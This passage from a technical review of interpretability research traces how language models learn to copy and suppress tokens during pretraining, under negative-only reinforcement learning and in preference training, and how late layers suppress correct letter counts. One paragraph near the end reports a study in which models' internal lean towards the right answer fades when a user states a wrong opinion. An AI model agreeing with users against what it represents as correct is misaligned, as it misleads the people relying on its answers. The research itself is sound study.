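| OLMo-1B, IOI | Stream at the second "John" | +0.045 | −5.137 |
| GPT-2, run 1, IOI | Output of the first MLP layer | +1.123 | −4.081 |
| GPT-2, run 2, IOI | Output of the first MLP layer | +1.472 | −4.607 |
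| Pythia 160M, Greater-Than | Stream at the starting year | +0.082 | −0.737 |
| Pythia 410M, Greater-Than | Stream at the starting year | +0.097 | −0.667 |
| Pythia 1B, Greater-Than | Stream at the starting year | +0.319 | −0.732 |

The best evidence outside Pythia comes from the two GPT-2 models that Stanford researchers trained from scratch, because Dahiya and Blondin also traced a suppressing head in them. At step 1,500, replacing the output of the future suppressor changed the logit difference by only about −0.002 in each run. At the end of training, the same replacement lowered the difference by 1.93 in one run and 1.51 in the other. The order of development was the same in both runs, although the suppressor was a different head in each.

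OLMo provides less evidence because its accuracy at the early checkpoint was 43.7%, not far below chance, and the early effect was far smaller than the later one.

In the Greater-Than task, a model completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1723 to the year 17", where the next two digits should be above 23. The score is the probability of valid endings minus that of invalid ones. The starting year changed from harmful to helpful in all three models, but the 410M model was already right 55% of the time at the early checkpoint. A reversal inside a model can therefore happen without its performance falling below chance.

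Results on a factual recall task with a distracting second fact are closer to the original result. In a typical prompt, the model reads the capital of one country, then of another, and must then recall the first. Accuracy dropped from 57% to 8% by step 3,000 and later recovered to 92%. The head that eventually lowers the distracting answer had almost no effect while accuracy was low. Nobody has tested whether copying heads cause the drop.

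Subject-verb agreement showed no reversal. In sentences with a misleading noun between the subject and verb, replacing the residual stream at that noun helped slightly at every checkpoint.

Dahiya and Blondin therefore claim the full sequence, copying followed by suppression, only for the three main Pythia models. They also point out that these models are small, the tasks are highly structured, and the official checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart. In the 160M model, nearly all of the change in the suppressing head's attention happens between two neighbouring checkpoints.

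### What changed since the workshop version

*Detection Without Suppression*, an earlier version of this research that appeared at an ICML workshop in 2026, reported the dip in 15 training runs and almost the same reversal at the second "John" (+0.94 and −4.13). It explained the dip as the model's failure to act on information it already had.

The main evidence came from a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations. During the dip, the probe classified the name as repeated or new with 99% accuracy from the residual stream at the second "John", while the model chose the right name only 41% of the time. But a probe on the untrained model reached about 89%, so most of that accuracy didn't depend on anything the model had learned.

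In the later paper, Dahiya and Blondin tested whether this information causes the wrong preference. They found the direction in the residual stream that best separates repeated from new names and subtracted it at the 160M floor. Accuracy fell from 31.7% to 29.0%, and to 23.0% when they subtracted four times as much. Random directions had almost no effect, so the repetition signal was already slightly useful. The new explanation is that the heads that copy "John" cause the wrong preference. The workshop abstract doesn't mention these heads.

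The account of suppression also changed. *Detection Without Suppression* reported that the S-inhibition heads in the trained model had 10.8 times the name movers' effect on the logit difference, but found no large effect from them during the dip. In GPT-2 small, S-inhibition heads work by steering the name movers towards "Mary", so an ablation that includes this indirect effect also counts the resulting change in the name movers' output. The ratio therefore doesn't show that suppression matters 10.8 times as much as promotion. The later paper doesn't repeat it, and instead follows one head per model and measures how much that head directly suppresses "John".

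The workshop version reported an effect of exactly zero from patching a different position. If that position came before the second "John", the effect had to be zero, because the two sentences, and therefore their activations, are identical up to that point. The random vectors in the later paper are a better control. They show large effects at other positions, but the effect changes sign only at the second "John".

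### Copy suppression heads across model sizes

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), Tigges, Hanna and colleagues followed the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit through the training of Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. At each checkpoint, they searched for the circuit automatically and scored how much each of its attention heads behaved like a name mover, a copy suppression head or another known type.

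Name movers appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens of training in models of different sizes, just before or as the models learned the task. Copy suppression heads appeared in the same period, though how quickly they developed and how strong they became varied more. Pythia trains on 2.1 million tokens per step, so this period runs from about step 950 to step 3,800. That range includes both the dip and the start of the recovery, and is too broad to show which type of head came first.

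Copy suppression heads help with the task in Pythia but oppose the right answer in GPT-2 small. Tigges and colleagues explain that in Pythia both names are already strong predictions when these heads act, and that the heads lower the one that has occurred more often, "John". This supports the idea that the same rule can help or hurt depending on what earlier layers predict. In the fully trained 160M model, copy suppression heads and name movers together account for over 70% of the direct effect on the logit difference.

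Head 4.6 of Pythia-160M appears in both studies. Tigges and colleagues report that it started to act as a name mover after about 4 billion tokens (roughly step 1,900) and stopped at about 30 billion, and that other heads took over. It is also among the 21 copying heads that Dahiya and Blondin found at the floor, at step 2,000. A head can therefore pass a test for name movers while mainly promoting the wrong name.

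Tigges and colleagues also wrote that performance generally doesn't decline once a model begins to learn a task. This doesn't rule out a dip before accuracy starts to rise. Their detailed analysis of the circuit begins only once all its parts are present, and it included only heads whose removal made the model worse at the task. That criterion would have excluded heads that harmfully copied "John".

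### Does suppression have to wait for a mistake?

The simplest explanation for why copying comes first is that there is nothing to suppress until the model predicts a wrong token, since training pushes a token down by no more than the probability the model gives it. McDougall and colleagues suggested testing a similar idea, that negative heads form to correct naive copying, by checking whether negative heads appear in training checkpoints as other heads begin to copy.

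The Pythia results match that prediction. The clearest evidence on timing comes from the separate 160M run, where Dahiya and Blondin applied the same intervention to the copying heads and to a group of 15 suppressing heads. The copying heads reliably did harm from step 1,800, while the suppressing heads reliably helped only from step 6,000.

But timing alone can't show that one caused the other. McDougall and colleagues also warn that a head may form for one reason and later reduce the loss mainly in another way.

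The IOI sentences are probably not the reason, because "John" is too improbable at the floor for training to push it down much. A head that goes from almost inactive to fully attending within 1,000 steps presumably learns from other text, which no one has identified, where copying produces more confident mistakes.

### Does the training data fix the order?

Copying may also come first because it pays off more often. Dahiya and Blondin trained a small GPT-2-style model on Wikipedia text and replaced a fixed share of the sequences with IOI sentences. They then tested it on names that hadn't appeared in the added sentences:

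| Share of IOI sequences | Lowest accuracy in the dip | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Never learns the task | 28.3% |
| 5% | 45.7% | 90.3% |
| 15% | 46.7% | 91.0% |
| 30% | No dip | 75.7% |

The dip appeared at 5% and 15% in all three runs with different random seeds. At 30%, the models were already above chance at the first test after training began, so the dip either didn't happen or ended before that test. How often training penalizes the wrong name affects whether the models learn to copy before they learn to suppress. The tests measured only accuracy, so they don't show which heads formed first.

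A second experiment used sequences of three symbols. In 90% to 98% of them, the right answer was to repeat the last symbol. In the rest, the last symbol matched the first, and the right answer was the middle one. All ten models fell below chance on the rarer sequences before learning them. This shows that a common rule with rare exceptions can cause a dip even in data without grammar or names. The task is a very simplified kind of copying, however, and by design, a model that has learned only the common rule will fail on the exceptions.

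The third experiment used ordinary web text with no added task. Two small models developed a preference for the repeated name, and replacing the stream at the second "John" improved the logit difference at 110 of 111 checkpoints. Neither model developed a strong preference for "Mary" by the end. Harmful copying can evidently persist for a long time without the model learning an effective correction.

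Research on induction heads also shows that whether copying develops depends on the training data. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) varied the share of training passages that contained a repeated pair of tokens. Induction heads were stronger when more passages contained a repeated pair, and none formed when only 30% did.

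The amount of repetition had no significant effect on when the heads appeared. That depended on the batch size B (in sequences) and the context length C (in tokens):

tokens before induction heads appear ≈ e^13.26 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

For Pythia's batches of 1,024 sequences with 2,048 tokens each, the formula gives about 0.8 billion tokens, or step 390. The formula doesn't depend on model size, so induction heads should begin to form well before the floor in all three Pythia models, but they aren't necessarily the heads that copy "John".

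The two explanations are compatible. If repetition is common and reliable, copying reduces the loss early in training, and its mistakes then give a suppressing head something to correct. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers would have to prevent or delay copying and see what happens to suppression.

### Training a model with less reason to copy

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues ran an experiment close to this one in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025). They trained two one-billion-parameter models in the same way as Pythia, on 41.7 billion tokens. One model learned from every token. The other was trained with a method called HAPAX, which leaves a token out of the loss if it has already followed the same preceding token earlier in the text. For example, once "Harry Potter" has appeared, a later "Potter" after "Harry" doesn't count. This removed 31.7% of the tokens from the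 loss.

At step 5,000, the HAPAX model's accuracy on random sequences that repeat was 13.3%, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model. Leaving out the same number of tokens at random gave 93.5%, so the drop came from which tokens were left out. In the ordinary model, 12 of 128 heads strongly attended to the token that an induction head would copy, compared with one in the HAPAX model. The HAPAX model was also worse at picking a person's name out of a sentence after five examples, getting 19.9% correct while the ordinary model got 72.0%.

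Şahin and colleagues examined the ten heads in each model that attended most to the token an induction head would copy. Six of the ten in the HAPAX model lowered that token's probability, compared with two in the ordinary model. The researchers liken these heads to anti-induction heads. If suppression could develop only after strong induction heads, the HAPAX model should have had fewer of them.

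However, HAPAX does more than take away the reward for copying. After a second "Harry", the loss ignores every case in which "Potter" follows and keeps every case in which something else does. Among the cases that count, "Potter" is always wrong, so the average push on its logit is

0 − p(Potter)

which is negative however small the probability is. The model can learn to predict "Potter" after "Harry" from the first occurrence in each text, without any copying head, and HAPAX then trains it not to do so a second time. This probably explains why the HAPAX model became less likely to repeat natural text as training went on. It may also explain the six suppressing heads. They are compatible with the idea that suppression needs a wrong prediction, but they suggest that the prediction needn't come from copying.

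HAPAX also leaves some copying in place, because the model still learns from a repeated word if the word before it is different. In "John gave a drink to Mary", "Mary" has appeared earlier in the text but the pair "to Mary" is new, so the model still learns from "Mary".

Nobody appears to have tested HAPAX models on the IOI task or checked whether their suppressing heads respond to predictions, as head 10.7 in GPT-2 small does. Şahin and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 100 steps and released checkpoints, so the IOI test would be fairly easy to run. The dip should be shallower in HAPAX models if copying causes it.

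A cleaner test of whether copying comes first would leave out every token whose predecessor has already occurred in the text, whether or not the old continuation follows. This would remove the direct reward both for induction and for suppressing it. Intervening on the induction heads directly seems less promising. When Şahin and colleagues penalised the attention pattern of induction heads, the model learned to copy by attending to a neighbouring position. When they repeatedly reset the weights of induction heads in a 160M model, it ended up with three times as many induction heads.

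## Do fine-tuning and reinforcement learning work by pushing wrong answers down?

Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning work partly by pushing wrong answers down. In reinforcement learning on maths problems, penalising only a model's wrong answers can improve it about as much as standard training, which also rewards right answers. This doesn't hold for every model, and it tends to fail in long training runs. The penalty also raises other answers' logits by as much as it lowers the wrong one's, so this training doesn't work by suppression alone.

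### Separating the two signals

In pretraining, every example supplies the right token, so promotion and suppression always happen together. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards makes it possible to separate them. The model writes several responses to a problem, and a program checks each final answer. Every token in a response gets the same reward, +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. Training makes rewarded responses more probable and penalised ones less probable. DeepSeek used this method to train its reasoning model R1.

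Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, split the training objective into two parts. If π(y) is the probability that the model writes response y, the losses are

positive sample reinforcement: −Σ π(y), summed over right responses

negative sample reinforcement: Σ π(y), summed over wrong responses

They trained models on each part alone and compared them with models trained by two standard algorithms that use both parts. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) trains a second network to estimate how well a response is going. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) compares each response with other responses to the same problem.

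### Training on wrong answers alone

The main experiment used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model from Alibaba, and 7,500 training problems from the MATH collection, with eight responses to each. Zhu and colleagues tested the trained models on other MATH problems and on two American school competitions, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023.

They measured Pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k responses is right. A model that solves a problem in 10% of its attempts has a 57% chance of solving it at least once in eight. Pass@1 therefore measures reliability, while Pass@256 measures how many problems the model can solve at all. To estimate it, they generated n responses per problem, counted the c right ones and averaged this over all problems:

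Pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The results, in percent, were:

| Training | MATH, k = 1 | MATH, k = 256 | AIME, k = 1 | AIME, k = 256 | AMC, k = 1 | AMC, k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 | 41.0 | 100.0 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 | 62.0 | 97.5 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 | 61.7 | 97.5 |
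| Right responses only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 | 62.6 | 92.5 |
| Wrong responses only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 100.0 |

A model that was never rewarded for right answers came within two percentage points of the best Pass@1 on every benchmark. It also matched or beat the untrained model at Pass@256, whereas training on right responses alone reduced the number of problems the model could solve. The AIME differences are small in absolute terms, since the competition has 30 problems and 53.3% against 46.7% is a difference of two.

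Zhu and colleagues trained the second model, Qwen3-4B, with its long "thinking" phase turned off. On MATH, negative-only training brought Pass@1 to 94.0% and GRPO brought it to 93.9%, both close to the 94.5% the model reaches when it thinks first. Positive-only training produced no improvement. The negative signal seems to have brought out an ability the model already had in thinking mode.

### One step with three tokens

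Zhu and colleagues explain the result with the gradient for a single token. If the model sampled token y in a wrong response, the pushes on the logits are proportional to

push on the sampled token = −p(y) (1 − p(y))

push on any other token v = +p(y) p(v)

For a right response, both signs are reversed. The objective used in training divides each probability by its value when sampled, so the common factor p(y) cancels in the first update. For a right response, this leaves −(1 − p(y)) for the sampled token and +p(v) for each other token v, which is the cross-entropy gradient with the sampled token as the right one.

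Suppose the next token determines how the model will solve an equation. "Factor" has a probability of 0.3, "Substitute" 0.1 and "Guess" 0.6, and only the first two lead to the right answer. One full step then gives:

| | Factor | Substitute | Guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Push after a right response with "Factor" | +0.70 | −0.10 | −0.60 |
| Probability after it | 0.59 | 0.09 | 0.32 |
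| Push after a wrong response with "Guess" | +0.30 | +0.10 | −0.40 |
| Probability after it | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.44 |

Rewarding "Factor" makes "Substitute" less probable, even though "Substitute" would also have worked, whereas penalising "Guess" makes both good methods more probable. The penalty doesn't indicate which alternatives are right, so the probability goes to those that were already likely. If "Factor" had been another mistake, it would have gained just as much. Negative-only training therefore depends on the model's other likely answers being reasonable.

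The formula has two other useful properties. When a wrong response contains a token to which the model assigned a probability close to 1, such as a routine piece of grammar, the update to that token is very small because 1 − p(y) is close to zero. Updates against a mistake also stop once the model no longer samples responses that contain it.

The two losses are more alike than these examples suggest, because the probabilities of all right and wrong responses add up to one. Minimising the probability of the wrong responses is therefore the same as maximising the probability of the right ones. With unlimited samples, both losses would give the same average pushes, which in the example are +0.18 for "Factor", +0.06 for "Substitute" and −0.24 for "Guess".

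The differences in the results must therefore come from how training works in practice, where a batch contains only a few responses to each problem. If the model happens to sample "Factor" and gets a reward, "Factor" becomes more probable and "Substitute" less so, and "Factor" is then more likely to be sampled and rewarded again. The model can thus end up using only one right method by chance. Penalising wrong responses doesn't make one right method more probable at the expense of another. Averaging over the tokens of each response and limiting the size of updates also break the equality.

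This fits what Zhu and colleagues saw during training. The entropy of the model's predictions fell quickly with positive samples and stayed close to its original level with negative ones.

Performance declined after hundreds of steps of negative-only training. Zhu and colleagues avoided this with Weighted-REINFORCE, which also trains on right responses but gives them a tenth of the normal weight. It scored 76.6% on MATH at Pass@1, matching PPO, and 96.7% at Pass@256. Rewarding right responses slightly may be enough to keep the model stable.

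### Results on other models

Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, found similar benefits in two Qwen models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1. Apart from AIME 2024, they tested the models on four benchmarks that differed more from the training problems. The scores, in percent, were:

| Trained on | 1.5B, AIME 2024 | 1.5B, other four | 7B, AIME 2024 | 7B, other four |
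|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 28.8 | 41.3 | 55.3 | 59.8 |
| Right and wrong responses | 36.4 | 44.9 | 54.4 | 64.7 |
| Wrong responses only | 35.0 | 46.1 | 54.9 | 64.7 |
| Right responses only | 34.0 | 44.1 | 49.2 | 61.3 |

Negative-only training matched or beat standard training on the other four benchmarks. It also held up better when the researchers added distracting text to the prompt. In a longer run on the smaller model, they trained on only wrong responses in the first two stages and on both right and wrong responses in the last. This gave the best average over all their tests, 49.6%, compared with 49.0% for only wrong responses throughout and 47.5% for both kinds throughout.

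Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, reached a less favourable conclusion. They trained three models for 300 steps on right responses, wrong responses or both:

- **Qwen2.5-Math-7B**, which Zhu and colleagues also used, improved with either kind alone but improved more with both.
- **DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B**, the larger of the two models that Mu and colleagues trained, got worse with either kind alone.
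- **Qwen3-8B-Base** learned to guess answers without reasoning when trained only on right responses. With only wrong responses, it made no steady progress and sometimes wrote garbled text.

If the penalty kept moving probability away from the likely tokens, some of it would eventually go to tokens that make no sense in the context, which would explain the garbled text. Qwen2.5-Math-7B was pretrained on a great deal of mathematical reasoning, so its next most likely tokens were probably better.

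The conflicting results on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B are harder to explain. The two groups used different training problems, and they may also have weighted the wrong responses differently. Mu and colleagues computed GRPO's usual scores before discarding the right responses. With eight responses per problem, this penalizes a wrong response seven times as much when the other seven are right as when only one is. If all eight are wrong, there is no penalty. Zhu and colleagues, whose split Tang and colleagues followed, gave every wrong response the same penalty, even on problems the model never solves, where the probability taken from one wrong answer is most likely to go to another. Neither group tested whether this explains the conflict.

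Tang and colleagues also varied the weights on right and wrong responses when training Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The ratio mattered more than the absolute weights, and giving right responses half the weight of wrong ones worked best. Too much weight on wrong responses slowed learning. It also widened the slight difference that can exist between the probabilities that the response-generating program and the training program assign to the same token. A large difference can make training collapse.

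### What right and wrong answers share

A wrong solution often contains many correct steps, and the penalty applies to all its tokens. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ResRL*, argue that penalising whole responses therefore also makes right ones less likely. They start from the gradient on the unembedding matrix, which is the product of the gradient δ on the logits and the final residual stream x. For two tokens, the overlap between these gradients is

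overlap = (δ₁·δ₂) × (x₁·x₂)

Two predictions therefore interfere strongly only if both their logit gradients and their residual streams overlap. Suppose a right and a wrong solution both contain "so x = 4" after nearly the same text. Both overlaps are then large, and penalising the step in the wrong solution undoes some of the effect of rewarding it in the right one.

Their method, ResRL, is meant to avoid penalising content that right and wrong responses share. For each problem, it finds the 64 main directions of the model's hidden states in right responses. It then measures how much of each token's state in the wrong responses lies outside those directions, and reduces the penalty for tokens whose states lie mostly within them. With only eight directions, the method still penalised some of the shared content, and with 128 or more, it also reduced the penalty for some mistakes.

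Qwen3-4B averaged 57.0% on six maths benchmarks with ResRL, compared with 52.1% with Weighted-REINFORCE. The gains were 1.1 percentage points on the 1.7-billion-parameter version and 2.8 on the 8-billion-parameter version. Lin and colleagues label Weighted-REINFORCE as negative sample reinforcement, although it includes right responses at a tenth of their usual weight. ResRL gives right responses the same weight, so the gain comes from changing the penalties. It could still be due partly to a smaller total penalty. Reducing the penalty by the same amount on randomly chosen tokens would test this.

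Even without ResRL's correction, Weighted-REINFORCE raised Qwen3-4B's average score from 42.9% to 52.1%. Penalising shared content evidently reduces the benefit but doesn't eliminate it. However, the model did slightly worse than before training on two of the six benchmarks.

### When the preferred answer falls too

The same problem occurs in preference training, where a model learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. A common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), increases the gap between the log-probabilities of the two responses. Like the logit difference, this gap can grow even if both responses become less probable.

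Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, call the cause gradient entanglement. Let g(c) be the gradient of the preferred ("chosen") response's log-probability and g(r) that of the rejected one. After a small DPO step, the log-probabilities change by approximately

change for the chosen response = K (‖g(c)‖² − g(c)·g(r))

change for the rejected response = K (g(c)·g(r) − ‖g(r)‖²)

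where K is a positive number that depends on the step size and the current gap. The gap can only grow, but the chosen response rises only if the overlap g(c)·g(r) is smaller than ‖g(c)‖². The rejected response falls only if the overlap is smaller than ‖g(r)‖². Some invented gradients show the three possible outcomes:

| Length of g(c) | Length of g(r) | Cosine | Change for chosen | Change for rejected |
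|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.3 | +0.4 K | −3.4 K |
| 1 | 2 | 0.8 | −0.6 K | −2.4 K |
| 2 | 1 | 0.8 | +2.4 K | +0.6 K |

In the second row, lowering the probability of the rejected response also lowers that of the chosen one. Yuan and colleagues often found that the rejected response had the larger gradient, which makes this outcome likely. The third row is a concern in safety training because the response the model should avoid becomes more probable.

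To find the source of the overlap, they fine-tuned GPT-2 small to classify the sentiment of short messages. When the two responses were just "Positive" and "Negative", the probability of the chosen response rose and that of the rejected one fell. When both responses continued with "sentiment", the chosen response became less probable overall, and its probability fell further with the longer ending "sentiment based on my judgement". The gradients for the two responses pointed in opposing directions at the word that differed, but in nearly the same direction at some of the shared words.

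Preference training can push down a word even when it is correct in both the chosen and the rejected response. Suppose the model gives "sentiment" a probability of 0.9 after "Positive" in the chosen response and 0.8 after "Negative" in the rejected one. Training pushes the word's logit up by 0.1 in the chosen response and down by 0.2 in the rejected one. If the model's internal state is almost the same in both places, the net push is about −0.1.

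The larger experiments used Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on a dataset of summaries. DPO tended to lower the log-probabilities of both the chosen and the rejected response. Methods that add a separate term for raising the chosen response's probability did raise it. The analysis by Yuan and colleagues also suggests concentrating on the tokens that distinguish the two responses, which is close to what ResRL does in reinforcement learning.

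### The squeezing effect

If both responses in a pair become less probable, the probability they lose must go to responses outside the pair. In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland describe a "squeezing effect", in which pushing down an already unlikely answer tends to shift probability mainly to the most likely one.

The formula for a penalised token shows why. Every other token's logit rises in proportion to its probability, so the leader gains most. In the equation example, suppose a dataset marks a response with the unlikely token "Substitute" as rejected, perhaps because its explanation is unclear:

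| | Factor | Substitute | Guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Push | +0.30 | −0.90 | +0.60 |
| Probability after | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.71 |

"Factor" loses probability although its logit rose and nothing penalised it. "Guess" gains more than "Substitute" lost. For a small step, a token j that wasn't penalised becomes less probable if

p(j) < Σ p(k)² − p(y)(1 − p(y))

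where y is the penalised token and the sum covers all the others. The threshold here is 0.36, so "Factor" falls and "Guess" rises. When the penalised token is "Guess", the threshold is −0.14 and both other tokens gain.

Whether a penalty spreads probability out or concentrates it thus depends on how likely the penalised token was. This gives reinforcement learning an advantage over training on a fixed set of preference pairs. A model that generates its own responses rarely samples an unlikely token, so training rarely penalises one. With a fixed dataset, training keeps penalising a rejected response even after it becomes improbable, although DPO's updates get smaller as the gap between the preferred and rejected responses grows.

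An experiment by Tang and colleagues fits this account. They changed the weight of the most and least probable 20% of tokens in wrong responses. The model's entropy rose when they penalised the probable tokens more strongly and fell when they did the same to the improbable ones.

A method called A3PO uses this result. At the start of training, it doubles the weight of the most probable tokens in wrong responses and the least probable tokens in right ones, then returns the weights to normal over 200 steps. Qwen3-8B-Base trained this way averaged 53.2% on three maths benchmarks, compared with 48.3% without the extra weight. Removing the extra weight from either group of tokens reduced the average to 50.8%, so stronger suppression and stronger promotion contributed equally.

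### What changes inside the model

All these experiments measure what a model writes. A model could make a wrong answer less likely by strengthening a head that suppresses it, by weakening a head that copies it, or by promoting a different answer.

In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025) followed the IOI circuit while they fine-tuned GPT-2 small on IOI sentences. The logit difference between "Mary" and "John" rose from about 3.6 to 6.3 after one pass through the data, 11.6 after three and 26.8 after 100. Most of the improvement came from heads already in the circuit, which did the same job more strongly. Some backup heads also became regular name movers. Head 10.10's direct contribution, for example, rose from 0.4 to 1.8.

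The negative name movers also became stronger, although opposing "Mary" can't help on these sentences. Copy suppression may explain this. Stronger name movers give these heads more to suppress, so they could write more strongly against "Mary" even if their own weights hardly changed. Restoring their original weights in the fine-tuned model would test this.

Chhabra and colleagues also trained the model on deliberately wrong answers. In one dataset, every sentence ended with the repeated name, "John". After five passes, the logit difference had fallen to −11.06. The name movers now promoted "John", and the negative name movers had switched to suppressing it, so they still counteracted the answer the model was learning to give. The S-inhibition heads, which normally steer attention away from "John", no longer had a significant effect.

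In the other dataset, the sentence ended with a random name that hadn't appeared before, so copying either earlier name was wrong. Indirect suppression broadened, with the S-inhibition heads now turning the name movers' attention away from both names, and the name movers stopped copying "Mary". Fine-tuning had changed a suppressing mechanism to discourage an answer that was wrong in the new data. But this was ordinary supervised training with a target name in every sentence, so it doesn't show what a penalty alone would do.

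GPT-2 small could already do the IOI task before fine-tuning. In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) chose tasks that their models initially did badly, such as addition, number sequences and finding the least common multiple. They fine-tuned three models with 1.4 to 6.7 billion parameters and searched for the circuit at each checkpoint. The circuit's connections changed two to three times as much, in proportion, as its set of components. New components appeared mostly in the middle and later layers.

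Learning arithmetic therefore seems to involve rewiring existing parts more than recruiting new ones. Whether the new connections promote or suppress is unknown, because the search method scores each connection by the size of its effect on the loss and discards the sign.

Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, compared six training methods on three models with three to four billion parameters each. They trained simple classifiers on the models' activations to tell preferred responses from rejected ones. GRPO and KTO made the two easier to separate, PPO and SimPO had little effect, and DPO and ORPO made them harder to separate in two of the three models.

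They then compared features before and after training. Many shared features pointed in a different direction after DPO, and many were weaker after ORPO. The weaker features may be a sign of damage rather than suppression, because ORPO also reduced one model's score on a test of general conversation from 6.33 to 2.12 out of 10.

Sinha and colleagues attribute KTO's result to its heavier penalty for undesirable responses, but the methods differ in other ways too. They trained only small additions to the attention matrices and kept the MLP weights fixed, so training could change when a suppression neuron was active but couldn't create a new one. They didn't ablate or patch individual heads or neurons.

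None of these studies links learning from wrong responses to a particular suppressing head or neuron. The most direct test would be to train two copies of a model, one only on right responses and one only on wrong ones, and compare them at the same accuracy. If penalizing wrong responses builds or strengthens suppressors, ablating those components should raise the centred logits of the old mistakes more in the copy trained on wrong responses. If it mainly weakens the components that promoted the mistakes, ablation would reveal little new suppression, even though that copy had learned entirely from its errors.

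## What happens when suppression fails or falls on the right answer?

If suppression is too weak, a model can give an answer it should have avoided. If the model suppresses the right answer, it can get a question wrong even though its earlier layers held the information to answer it. Researchers have reported both kinds of failure in open models. In most of these cases, the late layers also promote a wrong answer, and the measurements often can't separate the two effects.

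### A right count that doesn't reach the output

Open models from 2024 were poor at counting letters. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve of them, from the Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and Llama 3 families and with two to nine billion parameters, on prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". The right count was 1, 2 or 3 equally often, so guessing would give 33%, and most models scored close to that. The Qwen and Gemma base models nearly always answered "1", while the Llama base models spread their answers almost evenly.

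Datta and colleagues then trained linear probes to read the count from the residual stream. At the last token of the word, the probes were right more than 80% of the time in most layers, including on words that the model got wrong. At the last token of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction, probe accuracy in Qwen2.5-3B stayed below 80%.

To see where the right count loses out, they applied the logit lens to about 100 prompts that each model answered wrongly and measured

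gap = p(model's answer) − p(right count)

The gap widened mostly in the last two layers. The average contributions, in percentage points, were:

| Component | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| MLP in the second-to-last layer | 4 | negligible |
| Attention in the last layer | 9 | 0.2 |
| MLP in the last layer | 8 | 7.5 |

Datta and colleagues call these parts negative components, and together a "negative circuit" that suppresses the right answer in favour of a wrong but more likely one. The word "circuit" is used more loosely here than in the indirect object task, because nobody has traced how these components pass signals to each other. Here it refers only to a group of late components with a similar effect.

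The gap also can't show whether a component suppresses anything. Suppose the right count is "2", and before the last MLP the logits of "1", "2" and "3" are 1, 1 and 0. If the MLP adds 1 to the logit of "1", the gap between "1" and "2" grows from 0 to 0.42. If it instead subtracts 1 from the logit of "2", the gap grows to 0.36. The right count loses probability in both cases, but only the second is direct suppression. Some widening was also inevitable, because the gap presumably starts near zero and had to end above it. Early layers give every count almost no probability, and the model got all these prompts wrong.

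Datta and colleagues also used activation patching to copy the output of one head (layer 32, head 4) from prompts where Qwen2.5-3B favoured the right count into a prompt with a different answer. This moved the model away from the first prompt's count by 10–15% of the normal difference between the two prompts. The head therefore suppresses the right answer even when the model favours it, as the negative name movers do in GPT-2 small. Such a head may still lower the average loss by improving calibration. Datta and colleagues didn't test whether the models count better without their negative components, which would be the most direct check.

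A model's lean towards the right answer can also decline in late layers when a user states a wrong opinion. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) used the logit lens to measure this lean, which peaked 73% of the way through Gemma-2-2B's layers and 94% of the way through Mistral-7B's. By the final layer, it had dropped to about half its peak in both models. In Llama-3.1-70B, it was strongest at the final layer.

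### Why a successful probe isn't enough

A probe has its own weights, trained on many labelled words, whereas the model can only express the count through the unembedding. Suppose the residual stream consisted of two numbers, the first holding the count and the second determining the logits. A probe would read the count perfectly, but the model would never output it, even though no component had suppressed it. This may be close to what happens in real models. *Character Information in Language Models* (Acharya, Rimal and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Gabriel Garcia in which the direction for the count was nearly perpendicular to the unembedding direction of every digit.

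A probe may also pick up something other than the count. Acharya and colleagues trained probes on 16 models and compared them with simple predictors given only the word and the letter in question. In their first set of counting questions, word length alone predicted the answer 44% of the time, compared with 31% for always choosing the most common answer. The probes beat the best simple predictor in only two of the 16 models.

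Balancing the word lengths left other shortcuts in place. About half the questions with the answer "3" asked about the letter "e", so the letter alone predicted the count 46% of the time. The number of repeated letters in the word predicted it 59% of the time. After Acharya and colleagues removed these shortcuts too, the probes beat the simple predictors in 14 models, by up to 26 percentage points. So models encode some information about the count, but much less than a probe's raw accuracy suggests.

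Datta and colleagues ran no control tasks, arguing that their probes couldn't memorise answers because no word appeared in both the training and test data. The probes could still have used shortcuts such as word length, since a word with three "p"s is usually longer than a word with one. They couldn't have used the letter itself, because each letter had its own probe. In the rebuilt tasks, the probes were only about 10 to 15 points more accurate than the models' own answers.

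Even a well-controlled probe shows only that information is present. To find out whether the model uses it, researchers have to change the information and see whether the answer changes.

### When "not" is too weak

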